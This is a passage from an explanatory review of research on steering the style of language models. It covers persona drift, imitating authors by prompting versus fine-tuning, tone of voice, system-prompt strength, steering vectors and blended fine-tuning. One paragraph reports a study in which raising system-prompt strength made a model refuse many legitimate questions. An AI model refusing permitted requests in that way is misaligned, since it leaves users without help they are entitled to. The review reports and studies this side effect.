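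*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) uses rules closer to those in a style guide, such as "All responses must be snarky" and "Don't use any pronouns". The rules come from real users' conversations. Eleven models, mostly open ones, had to follow such rules for 50 turns. A reply counted as a success only if it obeyed every rule in force at the time.

| Rules in force | Average fall in accuracy, turn 1 to turn 50 | Fall for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
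|---|---|---|
| One from the start | 26% | Up to 12% |
| Three from the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at first, rising to three | 63% | 40% |

The 63% figure overstates the forgetting, because the model had one rule to follow at the start and three at the end. But once the third rule was added, accuracy fell below that of conversations that had all three rules from the start, so adding rules along the way seems to be worse than giving them all at once.

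### Why the opening text loses its hold

Li and colleagues proposed that drift comes partly from attention decay. To compute each new word, a model gives every earlier token a weight, called attention. The weights add up to 1, so as the conversation grows, more tokens share the same total. If the weights were equal, a 300-token instruction would get 30% of the attention in a 1,000-token conversation and 1% in a 30,000-token one. Real weights are far from equal, but they can follow the same trend. *Style Amnesia* (Lin, Chiang and Lee, 2025) reports measurements from Step-Audio 2 mini, a small model that takes in and produces speech. When told to speak slowly, the model gave the instruction 8.55% of its attention in the first reply and 0.59% in the fourth.

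A model can stop following an instruction that it can still state correctly. When Lin and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to sound sad, the share of replies that did so was on average 65 percentage points lower over the next three replies than in the first. Yet the model answered correctly every time they asked what style it was supposed to use.

Some evidence from SEQUOR fits the attention account. When the user replaced an old rule with a new one, accuracy returned to its first-turn level even late in the conversation, so length alone doesn't stop a model from following a new rule. After the replacement, though, accuracy tended to fall faster than it had at the start.

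Drift depends on the subject of a conversation as well as its length. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked activations in three open models to see how close they stayed to their usual assistant persona. The models moved away from it most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy, stayed near it in coding conversations, and sometimes moved back towards it in writing conversations. Moving back is a problem for a writer who has asked for a voice unlike the assistant's.

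### Repeating the instructions

The simplest remedy is to give the model the instructions again. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of doing this with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two smaller models. Each model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, and model judges scored how strongly the symptoms appeared, on a scale from 0 to 54, at seven points in each conversation.

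| Remedy | Average score at start | At end | Cut in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder | 26.6–26.9 | 10.6–10.9 | 22–27% |
| Full persona text again | 26.2–26.3 | 12.9–13.2 | 35–38% |
| Correction of specific behaviours | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The ranges cover two schedules, one fixed and one used only when the score had moved too far. Neither was consistently better. A separate model wrote the specific corrections, comparing the student's recent behaviour with the first few turns and describing what to change in two to four sentences. These corrections did much better than repetition, but the 87% probably overstates their benefit, because the model that wrote them used the same 18 symptom ratings that made up the final score. Some of the decline may also be natural, since a student who has already described losing their homework has less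 reason to bring it up again.

The repeated text had a short effect, perhaps because the software removed it after one reply. Scores barely changed across stretches that included a reminder or the full persona, but fell by about five points across stretches without one. This suggests that it would help to repeat important instructions before every reply, which a developer's software can do without the user seeing it. For comparison, Lin and colleagues tested a speech system that received the style instruction at every turn, and it lost no more than 3 points on emotion. Having GPT-4o mini restate the required style before each reply cut its average loss on sadness from 65 points to 30. For text, Kutomanov cites a 2024 experiment in which repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised by 22.3 points the share of rules that models followed.

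Repeating an instruction only helps with what the instruction can control. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stopped 40 stories partway through and had six models play the characters from there. In interviews held during the stories, the characters still had the right traits and relationships, with a median drift of zero. The software kept updating each character's goals and memories, which may have helped. Interviews may also miss some drift. Leins and colleagues note that models can stay in character when questioned directly but lose the character in open conversation.

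Even with the personas intact, the stories were flat. Only 7 of 240 ended with a goal achieved, and the most common ending was a standstill in which everyone waited. The researchers also removed the persona at each of 3,846 decisions to see what the model would do without it. About three times in four, the persona allowed the model's default action. Where the default and the persona differed, the default was more cautious. Characters with better interview scores did not depart further from the default.

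## Imitating a named author: prompts against fine-tuning

A model can keep a character's assigned traits and still write in its own style. Imitating a particular author is a harder test of style, because an author's voice comes from many small choices of word, rhythm and detail that nobody could list in full. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, compared giving a model a long prompt with examples to fine-tuning it on the author's books.

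### Twenty excerpts or every book

The researchers chose 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Cormac McCarthy and Sally Rooney. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all students or graduates of leading American creative-writing programmes. For each author, three writers and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) each wrote a passage of 200 to 450 words. The writers chose whom to imitate, had no time limit and earned $75 a passage.

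Writers and models worked from the same prompt, which the researchers prepared with five doctoral students in English literature. It had three parts:

- 20 excerpts from across the author's work
- a description of the author's style and voice
- a detailed summary of a real passage by the author, whose content the new text had to cover.

The description of Ottessa Moshfegh, for example, calls her characters "amoral, frank, bleakly funny, very smart". The summary requires a narrator who keeps watching footage of the September 11 attacks, in which a falling woman resembles a lost friend.

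For the fine-tuning condition, the researchers used only GPT-4o, because it was the only one of the three models that they could fine-tune through its maker's service. They trained a separate version for each of 30 living authors on the list. The training data took four steps to build:

1. They bought the author's books in electronic form and converted them to plain text.
2. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words that made sense on their own.
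3. GPT-4o described what happens in each passage, in order, and noted whether the narration is in the first or third person.
4. They turned each description into a request for a passage of a given length in the author's style, and paired it with the real passage as the correct answer.

This technique is called instruction back-translation, because it starts from the answer and works back to an instruction. In one example, GPT-4o describes a narrator who leads a monotonous life, often buys coffee from a 24-hour shop and takes sleeping pills. The answer is Moshfegh's original passage, in which the narrator gulps down the first of two sugary coffees in the lift. From many such pairs, the fine-tuned model learns to turn a flat summary into that author's prose. The researchers excluded the test passages from the training data.

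### A reversal among the experts

Each comparison paired a human passage with an AI passage that had the same content, and the judges did not know which was which. To judge quality, they chose the better-written passage. To judge fidelity, they also read the author's original and chose the passage closer to it in style. Three experts and five lay readers voted on each pair, and the majority decided. The experts were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work. The lay readers came from a group of 131 college-educated people in the US and UK.

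| Share of pairs in which the AI passage won | Long prompt (150 pairs) | Fine-tuning (90 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, quality | 17.3% | 62.2% |
| Experts, fidelity | 28.0% | 81.1% |
| Lay readers, quality | 56.0% | 68.9% |
| Lay readers, fidelity | 47.3% | 80.0% |

With the long prompt, experts preferred the human passage on quality in 82.7% of pairs, but after fine-tuning they preferred the AI passage in 62.2%. Chakrabarty and Dhillon write that lay readers consistently preferred the AI. This held except on fidelity under prompting, where lay readers preferred the human passage 52.7% of the time.

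Lay readers also disagreed with one another a great deal. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement ranged from 0.07 to 0.22 among lay readers and from 0.41 to 0.67 among experts.

### What put the experts off

The judges had to explain each choice in a few sentences. Lay readers wrote mostly about clarity and flow. One of them, reading an imitation of David Foster Wallace, asked why the sentences were "so unbearably long", although Wallace is famous for them. Experts more often quoted particular lines, and they discussed the narrator's point of view, imagery and sentence structure.

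Gemini's imitation of the essayist Roxane Gay, written from the long prompt, repeats one point in similar images, such as "a walking paradox in pink" and "a kaleidoscope of conflicting emotions". The human version shows the same inner conflict through a scene on a subway platform, where a feminist catches herself nodding along to a misogynistic song. All three experts chose the human version, and one complained that Gemini's had no concrete details or examples.

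In the fine-tuned imitation of George Saunders, a would-be assassin sits in a parked car, eating biscuits and listening to traffic reports while he justifies the killing to God. The human version explains his dilemma more directly. All three experts preferred the AI passage, and one felt that its run of rhetorical questions suggested hyperventilation.

The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the pattern and did not count how often each fault occurred. The prompt seems to have contained enough information, because human writers used the same excerpts and description to write passages that experts usually preferred. The excerpts were probably too weak to override the models' default habits, such as explaining an emotion instead of showing it. Fine-tuning changes the weights that produce those habits.

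Chakrabarty and Dhillon argue that nobody can specify in a prompt the features that give Marilynne Robinson's prose its effect, such as its long chains of dependent clauses. That seems too strong, since anyone can ask for such chains, though it is harder to know which sentences should have them.

### Individual votes, detection and cost

A companion paper, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), analysed individual votes instead of majorities. It used the same 28 experts and a larger group of 516 general readers, so only the general readers' results add much new evidence.

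The paper reports odds ratios, which make preferences look more extreme than they are, so the table converts each ratio back to a share of votes. Suppose the AI passage wins 58% of the time. Its odds of winning are 58 to 42, or 1.38, and the human passage's odds are 42 to 58, or 0.72. The odds ratio is 1.38 divided by 0.72, or about 1.9. This is the square of the AI passage's odds, because one passage's win is always the other's loss.

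| Readers and question | Long prompt: odds ratio | AI's share of votes | Fine-tuning: odds ratio | AI's share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Experts, fidelity | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
| General readers, fidelity | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

The experts' preference for the fine-tuned passages on quality was therefore modest, and a weaker result than the one for fidelity. Its margin of error runs from about 52% to 63%, and even that may be too narrow, because the fine-tuned condition contained only 30 AI passages, one per author, each compared with three human passages.

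Pangram, a commercial AI detector, flagged 97% of the prompted passages, 3% of the fine-tuned ones (one of 30) and none of the human ones. Clichés explained only part of what experts disliked about the detectable text. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between a passage's detection score and the experts' choices under prompting, compared with 1.3% after fine-tuning.

Detectors have improved since then. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, found that current general-purpose models match specialised detectors such as a newer version of Pangram. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts written by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. None of these texts came from models trained on one author, so a modern detector might still miss text from such models. The result does show that leading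 models still have recognisable default styles, which any style instruction has to overcome.

Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. Prompting alone cost about $3. The writers in the study would earn about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, though the AI figures exclude the work of steering and editing the text into a book. OpenAI plans to end new fine-tuning jobs in January 2027, so the particular route the researchers used will no longer be available.

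### What else differed between the two conditions

The prompted results combine three models, but only GPT-4o was fine-tuned. For experts, the change looks larger when GPT-4o is compared only with itself. They preferred its prompted passages on quality in 12% of pairs and its fine-tuned passages about five times as often. For lay readers, GPT-4o was already the best of the prompted models, and fine-tuning made no significant difference.

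The sets of authors also differed, as the prompted condition covered all 50 and fine-tuning only 30. In the companion paper, Chakrabarty and colleagues compared the two methods on the same 30 authors. From prompting to fine-tuning, the AI's share of votes rose by a median of 34.2 percentage points on fidelity and 13.4 on quality. General readers cast most of those votes, so the figures are little evidence of what the experts preferred.

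A bigger problem is that fine-tuning used, on average, 583 times as many tokens of each author's work as the prompt did. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of changing the weights from the effect of having more text to learn from. Results were no better for authors with more training text, but even the author with the least had nearly 900,000 training tokens. This suggests that a few books are enough, but doesn't show how well fine-tuning on 20 excerpts would work. Many current models can take several novels in one prompt, so a fairer test would give the prompted model the same books.

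Fine-tuning also trained the model on the exact task in the test, because each training pair linked a summary to a finished passage. The prompt showed 20 finished passages without summaries, so the model had to infer how the author would treat given content. Adding a summary to each example in the prompt would be an easy improvement to test.

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) showed in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that this kind of fine-tuning can restore a model's recall of text it memorised in its original training. Some of the fidelity may therefore come from recall, although the passages in the experiment shared little wording with the originals.

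The fine-tuned model beat imitations by early-career writers, who Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge may not be especially good mimics. Judges never compared the quality of the AI passages with that of the imitated author's own work, because they might have recognised the original or found it online. All the passages were under 450 words, too short to test plot or whether a voice lasts through a chapter.

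### Whether newer models imitate better

The prompted models date from 2024, and newer ones might make better use of the same excerpts. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Pro. The models had to imitate 100 Amazon reviewers, each chosen for a consistent writing style. They were given a sample of a reviewer's writing with either a simple request to imitate it or a longer prompt with explicit guidance on style.

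The researchers converted each review into a list of numbers that represents its style, then measured the distance between lists. Two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.371 apart. They counted an imitation as successful if it was within 0.265 of the real author's text.

Most of the models had difficulty imitating the reviewer, and their reviews tended to differ from the real ones. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do best, but it copied sentences and phrases from the sample far more than people repeat themselves. Anyone who puts examples in a style guide should therefore check the output for copied sentences before concluding that the model has learned the style.

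This test used less text per author than the literary experiment, and the authors were people whose style a model is unlikely to know already. It suggests that newer models still have the problem, but it can't show how well a 2026 model would imitate a famous novelist if it were given 20 excerpts and judged by a panel of expert readers.

### Describing a style and showing it

The simplest style prompt gives only the author's name. In *Decoding AI Authorship*, Alsadhan (2026) asked the same three 2024 models for poems in the style of Walt Whitman and William Wordsworth, and for tweets in the style of Donald Trump and Barack Obama. A classifier that used only eight measurements of each text could easily tell the imitations from the originals. The most useful measurement was perplexity, which is how unexpected a text's words are to a language model, and it was lower for the imitations.

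The imitations also had a smaller vocabulary. The 300 real Whitman poems contain about 64,000 words, of which about 7,400 are distinct. Claude's 300 imitations, on matching themes, contain about 61,000 words but only 3,300 distinct ones. Naming a poet seems to make the model repeat a few of the poet's most familiar mannerisms from poem to poem.

Examples of an author's writing help a model imitate it, at least up to a point. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) had models imitate 400 everyday authors from a summary of the content, with either no examples or five. The table shows how often a program that compares writing accepted GPT-4o's text as the imitated author's work.

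| Type of writing | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Emails | 85.0% | 96.2% |
| Forum posts | 56.7% | 63.7% |
| Blogs | 8.2% | 19.4% |

The high scores for news are weak evidence of stylistic imitation, because the program accepted 93.1% of articles from a model that had never seen the author's work. Subject matter and the conventions of news writing were probably enough for an article to pass. The blog results are more informative. Five examples more than doubled the acceptance rate, but about four in five imitations still failed.

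Going from two examples to ten made little difference. The texts were short and the models are now old, so a handful of examples is a sensible starting point rather than a fixed limit. Still, the result suggests that the 20 excerpts in the literary experiment may have helped little more than the first few would have alone.

The choice of examples also matters. Wang and colleagues tested using five examples on the same subject as the new text. For emails, the share of imitations where a program included the right author in its top five guesses fell from 69% to 36%. The researchers suggest that a narrow set of examples shows less of an author's range, but a separate measure based on explicit features of style barely changed. A varied set is probably safer.

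A written description can work better than examples if it names the right features, but a model describing a text's style can miss what is distinctive or invent features. Kim and Jurgens (2026), in *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, trained a decoder to write the description instead. They began with 1,010 style instructions, such as "Use antithesis for effect" and "Use short, punchy words". Models then wrote 1.8 million answers to questions from online forums, each following a random combination of one to ten of these instructions.

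Because the researchers knew which instructions had produced each answer, they could train the decoder to turn the list of numbers representing a text's style into the instructions most likely to produce that style. When a model followed these instructions, its output was 26.1% closer in style to a human-written text than the output of methods that gave a model the text itself.

This result is encouraging for people who write style guides, because the decoder's output is plain language that anyone can read and edit. But the researchers measured closeness with the same kind of numerical distance that the decoder indirectly learns to reduce, so a reader might notice less improvement. The training texts were also answers to questions, and imitating a literary voice may require features outside the 1,010 or a sense of when to use each one.

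### Changing word scores without full fine-tuning

LoRA and decoding-time control are cheaper ways to move a model towards an author. Ahmed (2026), in *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, tested both, along with a prompt, on TinyLlama-1.1B, a very small model. The decoding method counts which words follow one another in a body of text, then uses the counts to change the model's word scores:

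new score of word i = old score + λ Σ wₙ log Pₙ(i)

Pₙ(i) is how often word i came next in the text. P₁ doesn't depend on the preceding words, P₂ depends on the previous word, and P₃ depends on the previous two. The weights wₙ are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so longer matches count for more, and λ sets the overall strength.

Ahmed measured style by perplexity under the word counts, where lower means a closer match. On *Don Quixote*, the decoding method improved the match by 24.7% at a strength of 0.1, but higher strengths made the match worse and eventually produced nonsense. A one-line prompt to write like Cervantes improved the match by 76.7%. LoRA improved it by 93.3%, but Ahmed trained and tested LoRA on news headlines, so the figures don't show that it works better than a prompt. Headlines are short and uniform, which probably makes them easier to match than a novel.

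The decoding method's poor result may come from its formula. The logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, so the added term lowers the score of every word in the table. With λ at 1, a word that followed the previous two words half the time loses about 0.4 from that match alone, and one that followed them one time in a thousand loses about 4. A word that never appears in the source text loses nothing, because Ahmed's code changes only the scores of words in the table. Stronger steering therefore favours words that the author never used. This fits the headline results, where the share of generated words that were common in the source fell from 83% to 45%. The experiment is weak evidence against steering by word sequences in general.

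*Weightless Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) changes word scores more carefully, by estimating how fine-tuning would have changed them. The method runs the model over an author's existing text and records the model's error at each word. Suppose the author wrote "Her voice was a rasp", and the model had given "rasp" a probability of 15% and "whisper" 50%. The error is +0.85 for "rasp" and −0.50 for "whisper", with smaller negative values for the other candidates.

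The next step is to work out how far each correction should carry over to the text that the model is writing now. To do this, the method runs the model several times with random parts switched off. If the scores in the two places tend to rise and fall together, the correction carries over strongly. The new scores are then:

z′ = z + η Σ Mₛ rₛ

Here z is the list of current scores, rₛ is the list of errors at position s in the author's text, Mₛ is the estimated carry-over from that position, and η sets the strength.

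The researchers tested this method against ordinary fine-tuning and a prompt with five examples, all on the same small open models. The tasks were to write paper titles, headlines and tweets as a particular author would. The score for titles measured word overlap with the author's real title. With Qwen3-8B, the prompt scored 0.372, the new method 0.440 and fine-tuning 0.461. Averaged over the three tasks, the new method did slightly better than fine-tuning, and both beat the prompt. In a separate comparison, the new method nearly matched fine-tuning with less than 7% of the computation.

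This comparison is cleaner than the literary one because every method used the same base model. The results of the two agree, but a title gives an author little room for style, and a word-overlap score can rise as much from matching the author's subject as from matching the author's voice. The method also needs access to the model's internal workings, so it only works on models with public weights.

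## Keeping a consistent tone of voice

A company's house tone is usually easier to describe than a novelist's voice. It might just be friendly, plain and brief. It is harder to maintain that tone across thousands of answers, on subjects nobody listed in advance.

Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, compared a system prompt with fine-tuning for a voice assistant, whose answers have to sound natural when software reads them aloud. Fine-tuning worked much better. Restack, which sponsored the work, sells tools for running custom models, so it had an interest in that result.

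### Spoken answers from Wikipedia

The researchers needed questions paired with conversational answers, and produced them in four steps:

1. They took random sections of at least 700 characters from English Wikipedia, so that the data would not favour any one subject.
2. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote a question about each section and an answer to it.
3. The same model rewrote the answer in a conversational tone, keeping the content.
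4. A script scored the rewrite for reading ease. If the score was below 75, Gemini simplified the answer again, up to three times. The researchers discarded any answer that still fell short.

One question is about why a swimming pool closed. Gemini's first answer includes "after which it was filled in and the land was sold", which the rewrite changes to "so they filled it in and sold the land".

The researchers kept 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs for testing and trained three small models on the rest. They used LoRA for Llama 3.2 1B, an open model, and OpenAI's service for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini.

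To measure tone, they used the Flesch reading-ease score, a formula from the 1940s:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

An answer with 10 words per sentence and 1.3 syllables per word scores about 87, and one with 20 words and 1.7 syllables scores about 43. An answer passed as conversational if it scored at least 60.

| Answers that passed, in % | System prompt only | Fine-tuned on 100 examples | Fine-tuned on 9,000 examples |
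|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 29.4 | 90.8 | 97.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 45.6 | 90.1 | 97.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.1 | 23.2–95.1 | 97.4 |

The wide range for Llama comes from the training settings. With 100 examples, only three of the 18 combinations tried passed 90%. All three used the highest learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. With 1,000 examples, 11 combinations passed 90%. A hundred examples can be enough, but anyone training an open model should expect to try several settings or collect more data.

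Even at 97.4%, about 41% of phone calls with 20 answers would include at least one miss if failures were independent.

### What the reading-ease score misses

The Flesch score depends only on the length of words and sentences, so a rude answer can score as well as a friendly one. Nobody listened to the answers in the main comparison. When asked about a software tool, GPT-4.1 mini with the system prompt gave three short, clear sentences that would sound fine aloud, but they scored only 43 because of words such as "automates" and "deployment". The fine-tuned version's answer, which called the tool "pretty handy", scored 75. That answer does sound more like speech, but the two differ much less in quality than in score.

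The comparison also favoured fine-tuning because the training answers had been selected with the same formula used to score the results. The system prompt specified a conversational tone, one to four sentences and a Flesch score above 60, but it included no sample answers and no explanation that short words raise the score. A better prompt might have closed much of the gap.

A prompt combined with a checking script might have closed even more of it. The researchers used that combination to make their training data, with a stricter pass mark of 75, but they didn't compare it with fine-tuning. If each attempt were independent, GPT-4.1 mini would pass within four attempts 91% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower because some subjects need long words. Each retry also adds a delay in a live conversation.

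Marquardt and Brule also checked whether fine-tuning had damaged the content by measuring how close each answer was in meaning to the expected one. The similarity rose slightly for all three models, which suggests that the answers stayed on subject. However, a wrong date would hardly change the score, and a model as small as Llama 3.2 1B makes many factual mistakes. The results are good evidence that fine-tuning can fix a measurable habit cheaply, but weak evidence about how well a current leading model would follow a carefully written tone guide.

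### Turning up the system prompt

A system prompt can describe a tone, but it offers no precise way to ask for 20% more of it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, add a setting for this, which they call system prompt strength. At each word, the software runs the model twice on the same conversation, once with the developer's system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". It then combines the two sets of word scores:

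new score = target score + α × (target score − default score)

The difference between the two scores is the effect of the developer's prompt on that word, and α (alpha) sets how much of that effect to add again. When α is zero, the model writes as usual.

Suppose the system prompt asks for the voice of a six-year-old, and the sentence so far is "Bees". In this invented example, only three words can come next:

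| Next word | Target score | Default score | Chance at α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| utilise | 2.0 | 2.5 | 61% | 33% | 10% | 1% |
| use | 1.5 | 1.0 | 37% | 55% | 45% | 18% |
| slurp | −1.5 | −3.5 | 2% | 12% | 45% | 81% |

The prompt alone makes "utilise" less likely than it would be by default, but it is still the most likely word. At a strength of 1, "use" becomes the most likely. At 3, "slurp" does, because the method gives the biggest boost to the words whose scores the prompt raised most, even if they were unlikely to begin with. A small increase in strength therefore makes the voice more distinct, but too much turns it into a caricature.

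In the most relevant of the paper's five tests, models had to write like people aged 6, 12, 18 and 25. The test measured how far the text was from the right school reading level. Across five open models, the average gap fell from 2.7 grades to 2.1 at a strength of 2. In the best case, Qwen2.5 14B, it fell from 3.4 to 1.8.

A boost with a strength of 1 helped all five models follow rules that a program can check, such as length limits. Dong and colleagues report an average gain of 5.2 percentage points, but their results for the individual models average 3.1. Llama 3.1 8B gained 8.5 points, and the others gained between 1 and 3. At a strength of 2, four of the five models did worse than with no boost.

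The setting also made the exact wording of the prompt matter less, which is useful when writing a style guide. Across five wordings of the same instructions, the smallest model's accuracy ranged from 56.8% to 63.8% normally, and from 65.0% to 68.6% at a strength of 1.

The side effects appear when the prompt also limits what the assistant should do. Told to answer only questions in its own field, Llama 3.1 8B normally refused 17.9% of unrelated questions, and 60.6% at a strength of 1. But the share of proper questions it accepted fell from 98.9% to 72.5%. Replacing the default prompt with one that described the unwanted behaviour, an assistant that answers everything, largely fixed this. At a strength of 3, the model then refused 62.8% of unrelated questions and still accepted 96.2% of proper ones. The paper's headline gain of 45 points comes from this version. For tone, a developer could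 use "You write like a legal department" as the prompt to move away from.

High strengths can also cause wrong answers. Qwen2.5 14B, playing a student who is good at maths, got 92.5% of problems right normally and 75.5% at a strength of 2. Dong and colleagues recommend starting between 0.5 and 1 and increasing the strength only if the model still doesn't follow the prompt. The method roughly doubles the computation and requires the model's full list of next-word scores, so in practice it usually requires an open model.

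*Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023) described an earlier form of the idea, which also contrasted a custom system prompt with the default. At a setting equivalent to an alpha of 2, the output followed the system prompt better than ordinary output did in 75% of comparisons, and it stayed just as relevant to the user's question. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that both this kind of contrast and fine-tuning on realistic examples made models follow system prompts considerably better, but neither guaranteed that they would.

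Another way to strengthen a system prompt is to increase the model's attention to it, which acts directly on one suspected cause of drift. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) tried this on a very small Qwen model with an instruction to answer only in French. The share of long outputs entirely in French rose from 31% to 94%. With a somewhat larger model, the share of eight-turn conversations that stayed in French rose from 78% to 91%, but with only 32 conversations per condition, chance could explain the gain.

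### Steering towards a style

Steering vectors change the model's activations instead of its word scores. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of six emotions from about 54,000 Reddit comments that people had labelled by emotion. The direction for joy, for example, was the average activation for joyful comments minus the average for comments with other labels. They added each direction at every layer of a version of Llama 3 8B, at strengths from 0 to 0.35.

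In the study, 190 people rated the resulting texts for each emotion, from 0 to 7. Between no steering and the highest strength, the average rating for disgust rose from 0.75 to 4.86, and for fear from 0.85 to 4.80. Sadness, anger and joy rose less, and surprise didn't rise. Steering towards one emotion could also strengthen others. Texts steered towards anger, for example, also seemed more disgusted and sadder.

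The texts stayed easy to understand up to a steering strength of about 0.15 and became less clear above it. The highest emotion ratings therefore came from texts that readers found harder to understand. The experiment shows that people notice steering, but it included no prompted texts, so it can't show whether steering works better than asking for a sad tone.

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, did compare the two. They ran 10,000 ordinary requests through a model with and without a system prompt for a style, and took the average difference in activations as the style's direction, r, scaled to length 1. They then built it into the weights:

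W′ = W + α r rᵀ W

W is a table of weights whose output is added to the model's activations. The term rᵀW gives how much of that output already points in the style's direction, and the edit adds α times that amount. If the amount is 0.5 and α is 1.2, the edit adds 0.6, for a total of 1.1. After this one change, the model needs no style prompt and runs at its normal speed.

The researchers tested eight styles on Llama 3 8B, including happy, concise, French and rap. GPT-4o scored the quality of the answers and judged whether each had the right style.

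| Method | Quality, out of 10 | Answers in the right style |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 7.62 | 99% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 7.71 | 82% |
| Direction built into the weights | 7.13 | 95% |
| Direction, then fine-tuning | 7.95 | 96% |

The system prompt is slightly ahead in these figures, although Xu and Sheng write that their edit follows the style much more closely than a system prompt does. The prompt's lead is unsurprising, because the direction is an average of what the prompt does to the model. The edit did better only on mixed styles, where 95% of its answers were both pessimistic and poetic, compared with 75% for a mixed-style system prompt. The judge was lenient, though, because it was instructed to fail an answer only if it clearly lacked the style.

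The edit also kept its style in a test of long conversations, where the software deleted the oldest text once a conversation passed 8,192 tokens. The software deleted the system prompt at about turn 36, and the prompted model's adherence to the style fell to zero. This is a poor argument against system prompts, since a developer can easily write software that always keeps them.

### Where steering fails

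Some styles hardly respond to steering vectors. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) tested 36 writing traits on two open models. Steering worked well for formal tone, informal tone and bullet points, but badly for rhyme, screenplay format and third-person narration. A steering vector affects every word, so it suits qualities that run through the whole text better than it suits rhyme, which matters mainly at the ends of lines.

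Steering also works poorly for anything that needs specific knowledge. Xu and Sheng could not use it to produce a convincing botanist who specialises in subtropical orchids. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering matched prompting on personality traits but scored 51.4 to prompting's 89.1 when the model had to play a public figure.

A direction that works in one setting may not work in another. Subbiah and colleagues found their directions using short general questions, and many traits weakened when the models wrote emails or summaries instead. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which steering had a strong effect on some inputs, no effect on others, and the opposite effect on a few.

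Subbiah and colleagues also found that combining two directions lowered the average trait score by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and the method. When they combined four, most methods produced little or no sign of the traits. The pessimistic and poetic mix may therefore have succeeded mainly because of that particular pairing.

Steering the model more strongly to overcome these problems damages the text, often by making it repetitive. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026), a model steered towards carrots repeatedly wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". Perplexity, the usual automatic check on fluency, can miss this failure because repetitive text is very predictable. Counting how many different words a text uses was a much better guide.

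Macocco and colleagues also compared three steering methods with prompting and LoRA. Steering barely affected instruction-tuned models, while prompting and LoRA added the target topic more reliably and kept the text fluent. Steering may have done worse here than in the tests on emotions and chat styles because the targets were topics rather than tones. It did better than both prompting and LoRA at reducing toxic language, however. *Steering at the Source* (2026) similarly found that text becomes incoherent sooner when steering amplifies a trait than when it suppresses one. Steering may therefore be better suited to making prose less gushing than to making it more poetic.

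### An adjustable form of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning normally gives one fixed tone. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, make it adjustable by training two copies of a model on opposite styles, such as easy and hard vocabulary, and blending their weights:

blended weights = easy weights + λ × (hard weights − easy weights)

A λ of 0.5 gives a style about halfway between the two, and values below 0 or above 1 go beyond what either copy learned. The copy with easy vocabulary averaged 1.60 syllables per word when describing a teacher, and the one with hard vocabulary averaged 1.94. Blends ranged from 1.12 ("smart and caring") to 2.31 ("erudition and pedagogical efficacy").

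Length, vocabulary, sentence complexity, sentiment and politeness all changed fairly smoothly with λ, and quality declined gradually at the extremes. Some of these styles affected each other. For example, longer answers also had more complex sentences. The method needs two training runs and access to the weights, but the blended model takes no more compute to run than the original.

### Comparing the methods

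No experiment has tested all five methods on the same task, so the ratings below are a judgement from the separate results.

| Method | Strength of effect | Fine adjustment | Risk of side effects | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Medium | Low | Low | Low: ordinary use |
| System prompt strength | Medium to high | High | Medium: refusals, errors, caricature | Medium: all next-word scores |
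| Steering vector | High for mood, low for local devices | Medium: needs tuning for each style | High: repetition, loss of clarity | High: activations or weights |
| Fine-tuning | High | Low | Low to medium | Medium to high: a training service or weights |
| Blended fine-tuning | High | High | Medium: styles affect each other | High: weights and two training runs |

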